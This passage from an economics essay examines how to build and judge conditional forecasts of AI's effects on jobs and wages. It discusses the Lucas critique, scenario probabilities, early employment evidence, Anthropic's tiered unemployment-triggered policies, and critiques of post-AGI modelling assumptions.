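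Whether something is a cause or a result also depends on what is being forecast. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) study US federal debt in scenarios that combine faster productivity growth, more inequality, job displacement and a higher capital share. Job displacement is a reasonable input to a debt forecast, but it would be an output of a jobs forecast.

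Policy can affect how many people work as much as the technology does. Chandar imagines AI making the country so rich that the government could pay everyone a million dollars a year. He expects fewer people to work if the payment is unconditional, but a lot of people to work 40 hours a week if that is required to receive it. The AI is identical in both cases, so a long-range forecast of labor force participation needs to specify the policy as well.

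Even with a well-chosen condition, a forecast doesn't necessarily show what would happen if someone brought that condition about. The island commuter has a 90 percent chance of being home by eight if the ferry sails, but it sails on calm evenings, when the walk from the pier is also easier. She would not have the same 90 percent chance if the ferry were ordered out in a storm. Karger and colleagues similarly warn that worlds with rapid AI progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways, so the gap between their forecasts for the two is not a clean estimate of AI's effect. A legislator therefore can't infer from the 2.2-point gap in forecast participation for 2030 that slowing AI down would keep participation that much higher.

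### How much to put into the condition

A condition can contain so much of the outcome that nothing is left to forecast. "If AI replaces a fifth of office workers and they find no other work, unemployment will be high" is true but useless. Anthropic's extreme scenario comes close to this, because it assumes that AI does nearly all its work alone and creates no new tasks for people. Knowledge workers unsurprisingly lose out under these assumptions, but whether they mainly lose jobs or pay still depends on how quickly their pay adjusts.

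Some conditions about human control are nearly circular. In slides on the Bank of England's website, Korinek expects a much more prosperous human economy "if things go well", but things going well almost by definition includes prosperity. His claim that the price of machine-made goods keeps falling in "aligned scenarios" is more useful, because prices could rise even if AI does what people intend.

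Forecasts that are conditional only on what AI can do leave more to discover. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe a September 2025 conference at which they asked economists to assume that transformative AI exists and work out what it would mean for their own field. Some of the results don't follow from that assumption alone. Ben Jones concluded that physical experiments and regulatory approval would still limit the pace of innovation. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton found that a country importing AI from a monopolist could end up worse off even if the AI made it more productive.

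The opposite mistake is to add too many conditions. Five conditions with three levels each produce 243 branches. If the conditions are independent and the most likely level of each has a 60 percent chance, the most likely branch has about an 8 percent chance (0.6 to the fifth power). A company that prepared only for that branch would probably be preparing for the wrong one.

Grouping the conditions into a few scenarios limits the number of forecasts, but it assumes that the conditions change together. In Anthropic's scenarios, more capable AI also does more of its work alone and creates fewer new tasks. The typical American in its survey instead expected AI more capable than in the substantial scenario but with slightly less automation than in the modest one. A forecaster is better off conditioning on the one or two factors that change the outcome most and averaging over the others, provided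 she tells readers which ones she averaged over.

### The Lucas critique

People change their behaviour when policy changes, so a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument, now known as the Lucas critique, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He gave the example of a tax credit for firms that buy machines.

Suppose a machine costs $100 and loses 15 percent of its value each year, and the firm's money could earn 14 percent elsewhere. Using the machine for a year then costs $29. If a permanent government subsidy covers a tenth of the price of new machines, second-hand prices also fall by a tenth, and the yearly cost drops to $26.10. If firms know the subsidy will last only one year, they buy at $90, and a year later the worn machine is worth $85 because new ones cost $100 again. Using it that year costs only $17.60,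 so firms rush to buy.

The leading forecasts of the time treated every such credit as permanent. Lucas calculated that a one-year credit could raise investment about 4.5 times as much as those forecasts implied if firms expected the next one to come after about five years without it. He thought the ratio would be somewhat smaller with realistic delays. Part of the increase comes from firms that put off buying in the hope of a credit. More data on past investment would not have corrected the error, because firms' past decisions depended on the policy they expected then. A good record of predicting the next few quarters would not show that a model could compare policies, either.

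Forecasts about AI have the same weakness. Korinek and colleagues start from how easily Americans changed occupation between 2010 and 2019. One of the policies in Karger and colleagues' survey would pay workers displaced by automation 75 percent of their old salary for up to 18 months. Some would use the time to hold out for a better job, and others might retrain. A forecaster who added the payments to Anthropic's model would therefore also have to change the switching rate.

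Savers in the model don't look ahead either. Someone who expects to be much richer in 2030 has less reason to save today, which would make capital scarcer. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that including this effect could raise the return on capital substantially. That would probably mean lower wages, which depend heavily on how easily businesses can get more capital.

Forecasts can also change behaviour directly. If a forecast that electricians' pay will rise by a third leads enough school-leavers to train as electricians, pay will rise by less.

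Lucas argued that forecasters could hope to predict how people would respond to a rule those people know and understand, but not to a series of improvised measures. "If Congress passes wage insurance that starts when unemployment reaches 7 percent" is therefore a better condition than "if the government responds". But estimating the response to a rule takes experience with similar rules. Lucas thought even the 1962 tax credit would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to assess accurately, because it was new. Governments have no experience with the rules they might adopt for AGI.

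Governments respond to events too. Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* distinguishes forecasts from counterfactuals, which answer a "what if" question, and proposes modelling policy itself as a choice. By that standard, a projection of 12 percent unemployment with no change in policy is a counterfactual, because few people would expect Congress to do nothing. It can still show Congress why it might want to act.

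### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

Korinek and colleagues at Anthropic attach no probabilities to their scenarios, so nobody can score the scenarios for accuracy, whichever one 2030 resembles. One common score, where lower is better, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave an upheaval a 14 percent chance would score 0.02 if it didn't happen and 0.74 if it did.

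Parts of their work could still be tested. If AI does about 12 percent of the economy's work in 2030, growth should be near 5.4 percent and unemployment near 4.6 percent. The result that GDP will be 8.3 percent higher than without AI is harder to check, because nobody will observe the economy without AI. The other two scenarios would remain untested.

Karger and colleagues collected probabilities, so they could look for contradictions years before the outcomes are known. They checked that each person's scenario probabilities added up to 100 percent and that the conditional forecasts were consistent with the overall one, and they asked people to reconsider answers that failed. Even so, when the researchers later split up the variance, they found that between 11 and 21 percent of the economists' forecasts, depending on the question, were inconsistent. These economists' overall ranges were too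 narrow for the probability they had given to rapid progress. The study awarded prizes for well-argued reasons rather than accuracy, which is understandable because some of the outcomes won't be known until 2050.

Experts often express probabilities in words. Anthropic reports that some of the economists who read a draft of its model saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment than a scenario, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Calling a scenario a thought experiment amounts to giving it a very low probability, but Anthropic doesn't report how many reviewers held each view or what probabilities they would assign. Its figure of around 10 percent for the extreme scenario is the share of survey respondents whose views fit that scenario,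 not the scenario's probability. If the other 90 percent each gave it a one-in-five chance, the average probability across all respondents would be at least 18 percent.

One defence for leaving the probabilities out rests on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where people can measure the chances, and uncertainty, where they can't. John Maynard Keynes later drew a similar distinction. He treated roulette as a case of measurable risk, but wrote "We simply do not know" about the obsolescence of a new invention and the position of private wealth-owners in 1970, then more than 30 years away. Forecasts of AI and the labour share involve both of these unknowns.

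Kay argues in *Radical Uncertainty*, a summary of his book with Mervyn King, that invented probabilities don't help anyone manage this kind of uncertainty. The book, published in March 2020, said to expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist, but Kay thinks it makes no sense to ask how likely an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 was. He adds that different guesses about the same thing do not make a probability distribution, however many times someone runs the simulation. This applies to Anthropic's survey, where the middle half of respondents' answers implied GDP gains of 3 to 19 percent. That range measures how much Americans disagree, and the true figure could easily fall outside it.

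King and Kay warn of "spurious precision". They recommend that decision-makers start with a story of how they expect things to go, ask which events could derail it, and choose a plan that would still work if those events happened.

Bayesians, following Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, reply that a probability measures how strongly someone believes something, and that people reveal their beliefs in the bets they would take. Someone whose probabilities are inconsistent can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. If she gives an upheaval a 20 percent chance and no upheaval a 90 percent chance, she should be willing to pay 20 cents for a ticket worth $1 if there is an upheaval and 90 cents for one worth $1 if there isn't. She spends $1.10 and gets back $1 whatever happens. Kay answers that sensible people decline most bets and admit that they don't know.

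A finance ministry has to judge how likely an upheaval is, even though a private citizen can decline to. Suppose a reserve fund costs $1 billion and would save $10 billion in an upheaval. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of upheaval is above 10 percent. Whether a minister builds the fund or refuses, the choice implies a view on which side of 10 percent the chance lies, but it doesn't require an exact probability. Kay and King's approach also requires some view of likelihood, because no plan survives everything and someone has to choose which dangers to prepare for. Experts may not settle which side of 10 percent is right, since the economists' median probability for rapid AI progress was exactly 10 percent.

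There is also evidence that numerical judgements carry information. When Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to the coarser steps that expressions such as "likely" and "very unlikely" represent, the forecasts consistently became less accurate. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, note the objection that unique events have no probabilities, and the reply that every event is unique in some way, depending on what one compares it with. The arrival of AGI would be unique, but it can also be compared with earlier general-purpose technologies or with other technologies that their developers said were coming soon, and these comparisons suggest very different odds.

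This evidence is much stronger for the near future. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) acknowledges that research on forecasting developed around questions that resolve quickly. That research supports asking experts how likely AI is to do a tenth of the economy's work by 2028, but it offers little support for a probability about 2050, where a wide range, or no estimate with a reason, may be more honest. Anthropic's scenarios end in 2030, so its economists could reasonably have given rough ranges. Perhaps they feared that the public would take any figure from an AI company as a statement about its products.

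### What a conditional forecast should state

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends building forecasts around conditional questions that bear on actual choices, such as how AI's progress would change under different investment or diplomatic scenarios. To be usable in that way, a conditional forecast should state:

- the outcome, how and where someone will measure it, and by what date, preferably as a level that people will be able to observe;
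- the condition, in terms an outsider can check, with a date before that of the outcome;
- the policy rules it assumes, and whether people know them in advance;
- what the forecaster held fixed or averaged over, including whether people remain in control of AI;
- a range as well as a central figure;
- the chance that the condition will hold and whose estimate that is, or the reason for not giving one;
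- whether it covers worlds where the condition happens to hold or the effect of bringing it about.

With invented numbers, such a forecast might read:

> If AI does 10 to 14 percent of the work in the US economy at the end of 2028, people remain in control of it, and Congress keeps the 2026 unemployment insurance rules, average US unemployment in 2030 will be about 5 percent, with an 80 percent chance that it is between 4 and 7 percent. The forecast averages over recessions and booms. Our panel puts the chance that all three conditions hold at 10 to 25 percent. We have not estimated what would happen if a law held AI to that share of work.

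## Can present data show which scenario is under way, and can policy wait for it?

A conditional forecast is most useful to someone who can tell whether its condition is coming true. Employment figures have given few clues so far. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained…* that US unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, with roughly one job opening for every unemployed person. Korinek and colleagues think this calm could mean either that AI's effect on the economy is small and will stay small, or that a much larger change has only just begun. They write that nobody can yet rule out any of their three scenarios.

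### Why calm data fit every scenario

The scenarios share the same mid-2026 figures for AI's reach (the share of tasks it affects) and its diffusion (the share of those tasks' instances done with AI). Each figure then follows an S-shaped curve to its 2030 value. For reach $m$, the curve is

$$\frac{m_t}{\bar m - m_t} = \frac{m_0}{\bar m - m_0}\, e^{\kappa t}$$

where $m_0$ is the starting value of 14 percent, $\bar m$ is a ceiling of 62.4 percent (all knowledge work), $t$ is the number of years since mid-2026, and $\kappa$ is the speed that brings the curve to the scenario's 2030 value. Diffusion follows the same kind of curve from 10 percent, with a ceiling of 100 percent. Multiplying the two gives the share of the economy's work that AI does.

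| | Mid-2026 | Start of 2027 | Start of 2028 | Start of 2029 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4% |
| Substantial | 1.4% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.1% | 12% |
| Extreme | 1.4% | 2.6% | 7.5% | 17% | 30% |

At the start of 2028, nearly four fifths of the rise in the extreme scenario is still to come. Ordinary job turnover easily hides the amount of work automated so far. AI's 1.4 percent of all work is equivalent to 2.2 percent of knowledge work. If AI does between half and nine tenths of that on its own, it has automated 1 to 2 percent of knowledge work. In normal times, 0.84 percent of employed knowledge workers become unemployed every month, so all the automation to date equals about 1 to 2.5 months of normal job loss, spread over several years.

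Bayes' rule shows how much anyone can learn from such data. For data $D$, the extreme scenario $E$ and the modest scenario $M$,

$$\frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(M \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(D \mid M)} \times \frac{P(E)}{P(M)}$$

The first fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the data are in the two scenarios. If it equals one, the data should not change anyone's odds between them. Suppose an official gives the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios chances of 50, 30 and 20 percent, then learns that unemployment is below 5 percent. Each row of the table starts from her original chances and uses invented likelihoods.

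| Date of the reading | Chance of unemployment below 5% (modest, substantial, extreme) | Her new chances |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 90%, 90%, 90% | 50%, 30%, 20% |
| Start of 2028 | 90%, 90%, 60% | 54%, 32%, 14% |
| Start of 2030 | 90%, 80%, 10% | 63%, 34%, 3% |

The same low unemployment rate tells her nothing in 2026 and nearly rules out the extreme scenario in 2030.

Productivity figures may help identify the scenario somewhat sooner. With the inputs above, the productivity formula implies that AI would add about 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth during 2027 in the modest scenario, 0.5 in the substantial and 1.9 in the extreme. The extreme scenario should therefore be visible by early 2028, but a recession or an energy shock could easily hide the 0.4-point difference between the other two. Anthropic's economists told Axios that the next year or two could reveal which path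 the economy is on, though other shocks might obscure the early signals.

The scenarios look alike today partly because Korinek and colleagues chose to start them from the same point. But the gain per instance and the share of its work that AI does alone already differ between the scenarios in mid-2026. Although these differences hardly affect total employment while AI does so little, someone who could measure them directly could start telling the scenarios apart now.

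### What the employment data show

The clearest change is among young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from the payroll company ADP to track employment from January 2021 to June 2026 at firms with 3.5 to 5 million employees in total. They rank occupations by how much of the work language models could do. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11 percent after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while employment in the other three fifths rose by about 10 percent. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

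Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in these firms rose by 6 percent, and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The gap for young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Base pay has hardly changed.

The study finds a divergence but does not establish its cause. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, which could mean that something else is hurting graduates or that AI affects jobs by replacing what people learn from books. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT, as *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed jobs had returned to about their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. The gap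 is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, although *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds a more recent household-survey result compatible in size with the ADP gap.

Danish data allow a more direct test because they show which workers use chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared adopters with similar non-adopters before and after chatbots arrived. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the average difference in earnings and hours was close to zero, and they could rule out effects larger than 2 percent. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but the firms that adopted chatbots did not drive the fall.

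That is good evidence against the simplest story, in which a firm buys AI and stops hiring juniors. It is weaker evidence against AI as a cause, because comparing adopters with non-adopters misses whatever happens to both. It may also be the non-adopters that stop hiring, for example if an advertising agency uses AI to win clients from a rival that doesn't. Data from the expense-management company Ramp and the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs fit this possibility. Firms that use AI intensively grew their headcount 10 to 12 percent more than similar firms that were slower to adopt it, according to *Brief #14* of Windfall Trust's newsletter on AI economics. But the explanation may also be that growing firms spend more on AI.

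The Danish records end in December 2024, so they cover chatbots rather than today's agents. Even a similar study in 2030 might not show which scenario is under way. In both the modest and the substantial scenario, knowledge workers' wages that year are within half a percent of their level without AI, a difference too small to detect in a study that can only rule out effects above 2 percent.

In France, hiring and departures have slowed together. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, combines administrative records with a survey of firms' AI use. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. But endings of permanent contracts also fell, by 23 percent in the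 most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least exposed. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

A group of 100 such workers that used to gain 20 people and lose 20 each year would now gain 14.4 and lose 15.4. Hiring would be down by more than a quarter, while headcount would shrink by only 1 percent a year. Hiring is therefore the more sensitive signal, but it is hard to interpret. Fewer hires may mean that firms need fewer people, or only that fewer people are leaving and need replacing. Workers may also stay put because they see few openings elsewhere, which reduces replacement hiring further, whatever caused the initial slowdown.

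In November 2026, however, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*). A general slump can't explain why jobs exposed to AI did worse than others in the United States and France, but it may explain much of the decline in youth hiring.

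In July, Peter McCrory of Anthropic reviewed 18 months of the company's research and found no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. Unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. That comparison would miss much of any effect on young people, because the government classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked doesn't appear under any occupation. McCrory also noted that hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI had weakened.

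Lichtenberg presented the findings as a rebuttal of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in May 2025 that AI might push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. But McCrory forecast that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment over the next year, and both men could be right if unemployment rises later. In the extreme scenario, AI does only about 4.5 percent of the economy's work by mid-2027, and unemployment reaches 11.9 percent at the start of 2030.

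### Signals that move before employment does

The inputs to Anthropic's model change before unemployment does, which suggests watching them. The evidence on capability is changing fastest. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. The length was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours. At that pace it would pass 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, within a year.

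AI's reach and its gain per instance, two of the model's inputs, should rise as AI becomes able to complete longer tasks, but no formula converts task length into either. Most paid work is not software, and the results of other work are often harder to check. McCrory found no occupation in which people use Claude for every task. But the modest scenario assumes that the gain per instance doesn't improve before 2030, which is hard to reconcile with METR's trend. Slow adoption could still produce that scenario's results even if this assumption is wrong.

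Adoption is harder to measure. Two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI in early 2026, according to Genre and Parpais (2026), who surveyed about 7,000 firms for the Banque de France. Only 31 percent of those using it had seen productivity gains, although firms expected larger gains and a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. The model uses the share of task instances done with AI, which surveys of whether firms use AI don't measure. On the curves above, this share is 14, 19 or 25 percent at the start of 2028, depending on the scenario, so a survey would have to measure it to within a few percentage points to distinguish the scenarios.

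Another input to watch is the share of its work that AI does alone. Korinek and colleagues report that about half of conversations in Claude's app look like automation, with the user delegating a task and the model carrying it out. Among businesses that connect their own software to Claude, the share is about three quarters. The modest scenario uses the first figure and the substantial scenario uses the second, so a shift from chatting to automated use would itself move the economy towards the more disruptive scenarios. OpenAI's data show such a shift under way. Windfall Trust reports that the share of individual users of OpenAI's coding agent who had delegated at least one task worth eight hours of human work rose from 2 to 26 percent in six months.

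New human tasks would be evidence in the other direction. About 17 percent of Danish chatbot users whose employers promoted the tools had taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking AI output, compared with 8 percent of those whose employers did nothing. These figures don't show how many tasks appeared for each one automated, which is the ratio the model uses. But they suggest that the extreme scenario's assumption of no new tasks is too pessimistic for the AI of 2024.

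An official with a small budget for statistics would probably learn most by asking a sample of workers, every few months, which tasks they did last week, how many they did with AI, and how many AI did on its own. That would measure reach, diffusion and automation together. A monthly signal already exists for entry-level jobs. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues' summary of their update, announces a dashboard that will refresh the payroll results every month.

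### Waiting for the unemployment rate

A government could also prepare its responses and hold them until the data show they are needed. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed this in its Economic Policy Framework, which uses the unemployment rate as the main trigger.

| Tier | Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5% | Investment accounts for every American, wage insurance, easier occupational licensing, training grants |
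| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance that starts automatically, payments to people whose benefits have run out, rules on the pace of displacement |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, possibly with new taxes on capital, consumption or AI use |

The unemployment rate has advantages as a trigger. It is published every month, people understand it, and tying extensions to it by a fixed rule spares Congress from negotiating each one during a crisis. Anthropic also wants governments to watch participation, underemployment, wages and the labour share, but does not say what levels of these should serve as triggers.

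Anthropic's substantial scenario never leaves Tier 1, although the labour share falls almost as much in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980. Its extreme scenario reaches Tier 2 but may not reach Tier 3 by 2030, since its unemployment rate of 11.9 percent is below the peaks of nearly 15 percent in April 2020 and roughly 25 percent in 1933. If pay adjusts freely in the extreme scenario, the country is still in Tier 1 in 2030, even though knowledge workers earn 42 percent less than they would without AI. Windfall Trust argues that hiring and participation might be better measures, because many people would leave the workforce or never enter it. The unemployment rate would then lag behind AI's effects and understate how many people it has affected.

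Even when a trigger works, payments take time to arrive. In a hypothetical example, unemployment is 5 percent in December and then rises by half a point a month, somewhat faster than in the extreme scenario. A three-month average of 10 percent triggers extra benefits. State agencies then need three months to change their systems and two weeks to pay the first claims.

| Step | Date | Actual unemployment |
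|---|---|---|
| Unemployment reaches 10% | Mid-October | 10.0% |
| The three-month average reaches 10% | Mid-November | 10.5% |
| The government publishes that figure | Early December | 10.8% |
| Agencies finish changing their systems | Early March | 12.3% |
| The first extra payment arrives | Late March | 12.6% |

The delay is a little over five months. During that time, another 4.4 million people have become unemployed, in a labour force of about 170 million. A paralegal who lost her job in January, near the start of the rise, would use up her regular benefits by mid-July, because they last 26 weeks in most states, and would then go eight months without any.

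Better statistics would shorten this delay only slightly, because averaging and publication take seven weeks, while the agencies take more than three months. The three-month figure is an assumption, but Anthropic notes that many states needed months to implement emergency extensions during the pandemic, using old systems that also paid out billions of dollars improperly. The wait would be longer if Congress had to pass a law.

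The trigger could also be the rise in unemployment instead of its level. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending out payments once the three-month average unemployment rate is half a percentage point above its lowest value of the previous year. In the example, that happens in February, and with the same administrative delays the first payment arrives in late June, when unemployment is 8.1 percent. The paralegal would get it before her regular benefits ran out. Such a rule would also start payments in recessions unrelated to AI, but that is hardly a drawback for income support, because a family that has lost a salary needs the money whatever the cause.

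### Measures that help in every scenario

A policy can wait if the data will give enough warning for it to take effect in time. Benefit systems take years to rebuild, and the data may not show which scenario is under way until 2028, so that work has to start before anyone knows whether AI will make it necessary. Starting early is easy to justify because faster benefit systems also help in an ordinary recession.

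Other measures are harder to judge, partly because nobody knows whether any disruption will be temporary or permanent. Anthropic warns that some of its Tier 1 and Tier 2 measures could do harm if the disruption is permanent, by tying income more closely to employment.

| Measure | AI's effect stays small | Temporary disruption | Lasting fall in demand for labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster benefit systems | Useful in any recession | Pay people sooner | Can deliver new kinds of payment |
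| Wage insurance | Few claims, low cost | Replaces part of a pay cut | Ends too soon |
| Easier licensing | Raises employment, lowers prices | Speeds up career changes | Helps while people still do those jobs |
| Investment accounts | Modest savings | Too small to replace pay | Give people a share of capital income |
| Tax credits for keeping staff | Pay for many jobs firms would keep anyway | Can save jobs | Prop up jobs that won't last |

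Wage insurance covers workers who take lower-paid jobs, whom an unemployment trigger misses. If the paralegal earned $60,000 and takes a job at $45,000, a scheme that replaces half the loss pays her $7,500 a year. Anthropic cites US evidence that such schemes pay for themselves through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue, but results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Licensing reform addresses the model's other weak point, how easily people change occupation. About 24 percent of American workers hold a licence or certificate, so a laid-off office worker who wants to become an electrician may need a licence as well as training.

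Anthropic wants to open investment accounts now because savings take time to grow. An account of $5,000 earning 6.5 percent a year, the model's return on capital without AI, would hold only about $6,200 after three and a half years. Anthropic concedes that the accounts won't cushion job losses in the near term. They would matter more in the extreme scenario, where capital income grows most, but only if they held far more money than in this example.

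Tax credits for firms that keep their staff look poorly matched to what has happened so far. In the American and French data, firms are hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. A retention credit would reward employers for keeping people they are already keeping. It wouldn't help graduates who can't get a first job, and might hurt them if firms met their targets by holding on to current staff instead of recruiting. A hiring credit for entry-level jobs would address the problem more directly, though it would also pay for some hires that firms would have made anyway. Retraining, which the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey favoured, has a mixed record, though Anthropic reports significant income gains from short programmes tied to particular employers and industries.

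Windfall Trust reports that Dynan and colleagues recommend "no regret" policies that a government can start small and expand, such as a modernised version of the aid for workers who lose jobs to foreign trade, and public purchases of shares. Starting small limits the cost if AI's effects stay modest and gives agencies a working programme to enlarge if they grow. It also provides the experience that forecasters lack when predicting how people will respond to a new rule.

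Rules that limit how fast AI displaces workers are the policies least suited to waiting for data. Anthropic would support them at Tier 2 levels of disruption, provided they applied to every firm. In the extreme scenario, unemployment would probably pass 10 percent during 2029, when AI would be doing between 17 and 30 percent of the economy's work. By then, regulators would have to ask firms to take work back from AI systems they had reorganised around, which is much harder than slowing adoption when it has barely begun. A limit in 2027 would be easier to apply, but the employment data would not yet show whether the country needed it.

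## Do the models' assumptions and measures survive an economy run largely by AI?

Limiting AI's use in 2027 or taxing its profits in 2035 presupposes that people own and govern AI. Nearly all forecasts of jobs and pay presuppose this too. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2026) argues that AGI would break this assumption and several others that economists rarely state. He describes an economic model as reducing a very complicated world to about ten numbers and a few equations. In his view, economists usually solve the equations correctly, so their serious mistakes are in what they leave out. He calls most economic modelling of the world after AGI "irrelevant or actively misleading".

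### What depends on each assumption

Standard models assume that only people consume, since firms' profits go to people, who spend them. Kulveit argues that if AIs owned capital and had goals of their own, their spending should count as consumption too. The main wage result for full automation would hold even then, because a bookkeeper's pay would still depend on the cost of replacing her with compute, whoever owned the computers. But growth in the economy would no longer mean that people were getting richer. Pay would also fall in jobs that customers want a person to do. Suppose people spend a fifth of their budgets on live music, human teachers and the like. Such jobs earn 20 percent of national income if people do all the spending, but 2 percent if AIs do nine tenths of the spending and buy none of this work.

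Economists also mostly take people's preferences as given. Kulveit compares people living among AGIs to a five-year-old whose parents can change what she wants by explaining consequences or showing her something new. Jobs that rely on a taste for human company depend on preferences staying fixed, since a company selling AI therapy could talk its customers out of wanting a human therapist. Treating income as a measure of welfare depends on this too, and *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that AI could raise measured consumption by manipulating what people desire. Kulveit suggests that the law might have to protect adults' minds much as it protects children's. One commenter partly agreed, but pointed out that liberal societies already restrict addictive products without giving up liberalism.

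Wages depend less on secure property than every other kind of income does. Kulveit notes that ownership is often a database entry backed by a state that is willing and able to enforce it. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the whole gain in output goes to owners of capital, so people as a group benefit only if they remain the owners. The same condition applies to Restrepo's conclusion that wages and income from scarce resources, taken together, would rise. Compensating displaced workers with public money requires a state that can still collect taxes.

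The models also assume that the agents in a market can be counted, but AI systems can split into copies or merge. The standard argument from comparative advantage already fails to protect wages once a firm can copy its best worker cheaply. The assumption of competition is also in doubt, since a commenter on Kulveit's post expects AI, and especially its hardware, to concentrate market power more than earlier technologies did. Surprisingly, this would raise the wage a worker could earn. If it takes two units of compute to replace the bookkeeper and competing suppliers charge $10 an hour for each, she can earn $20 an hour. A monopolist charging $15 would let her earn $30, although she would also pay more for whatever AI produces.

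Economists distinguish labour, which people supply, from capital, which people own. AIs might multiply like machines and act like workers. The fall in wages under full automation comes from dropping this distinction, as Restrepo does when he lets compute perform all economically valuable work. Korinek also expects the line between capital and intelligent machines to blur. The labour share, however, depends on the distinction. Suppose that of every $100 of income, AIs that own themselves earn $70 for their work, people earn $5 for theirs, and owners of property get $25. The labour share is 75 percent if AIs count as workers and 5 percent if they don't, so someone who saw only the higher figure might wrongly think that human workers were doing well.

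### Ten assumptions at 60 percent

Kulveit illustrates the danger with a hypothetical analysis that depends on ten considerations, each of which could reverse it. If the usual view has a 60 percent chance of being right about each one, an analysis that takes the usual view all ten times holds in $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6 percent, of possible worlds.

The multiplication is correct only if the ten are independent. Secure property, human ownership, human spending and stable preferences would probably stand or fall together, depending on whether people keep control of AI. Suppose the chance that they do is 60 percent. Each assumption then holds with chance $a$ if people keep control and $b$ if they lose it, and the chance that all ten hold is

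$$P = 0.6\,a^{10} + 0.4\,b^{10}$$

Every row of the table keeps the overall chance of each assumption at Kulveit's 60 percent.

| Chance that each holds if people keep control ($a$) | Chance that each holds if they lose it ($b$) | Chance that all ten hold |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 30% | 6% |
| 90% | 15% | 21% |
| 95% | 7.5% | 36% |
| 100% | 0% | 60% |

So an analysis that rests on the same ten assumptions, each as doubtful as before, can hold in anywhere from 0.6 to 60 percent of worlds. The figure can also be lower than Kulveit's, because some assumptions conflict, and if two contradict each other, no world satisfies all ten. He gives the example of economists who treat AI as capital that anyone can replicate and also rely on comparative advantage to keep human work valuable.

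The calculation also treats a result as overturned if any one assumption fails, but most results depend on only some of the assumptions. One commenter asked which conclusions fail once AIs consume or influence what people want, and noted that predictions of explosive growth and a shrinking human share of income seem unaffected. A result that depends on only two of the ten assumptions holds in 36 percent of worlds even when the assumptions are independent, and in about half with the chances in the table's third row.

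An analysis can also reach a true conclusion for the wrong reasons. If each failure reversed a yes-or-no conclusion, a second failure would reverse it back, and the conclusion would be right in almost exactly half of possible worlds. It would be no more reliable than a coin toss, but a legislator should still treat it differently from a claim that is wrong 99 times in 100.

Kulveit's 60 percent is only an illustration. In the comments, he put the chance that the central assumptions hold at about one in a thousand for Acemoglu's 2024 paper and one in a hundred for an essay co-written by Philip Trammell, but he didn't show how he reached either estimate. His advice, which doesn't depend on these numbers, is that economists should either follow every important consideration, including politics and military power, or build a narrow model and state clearly where it applies, so that readers don't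 mistake it for a broad one.

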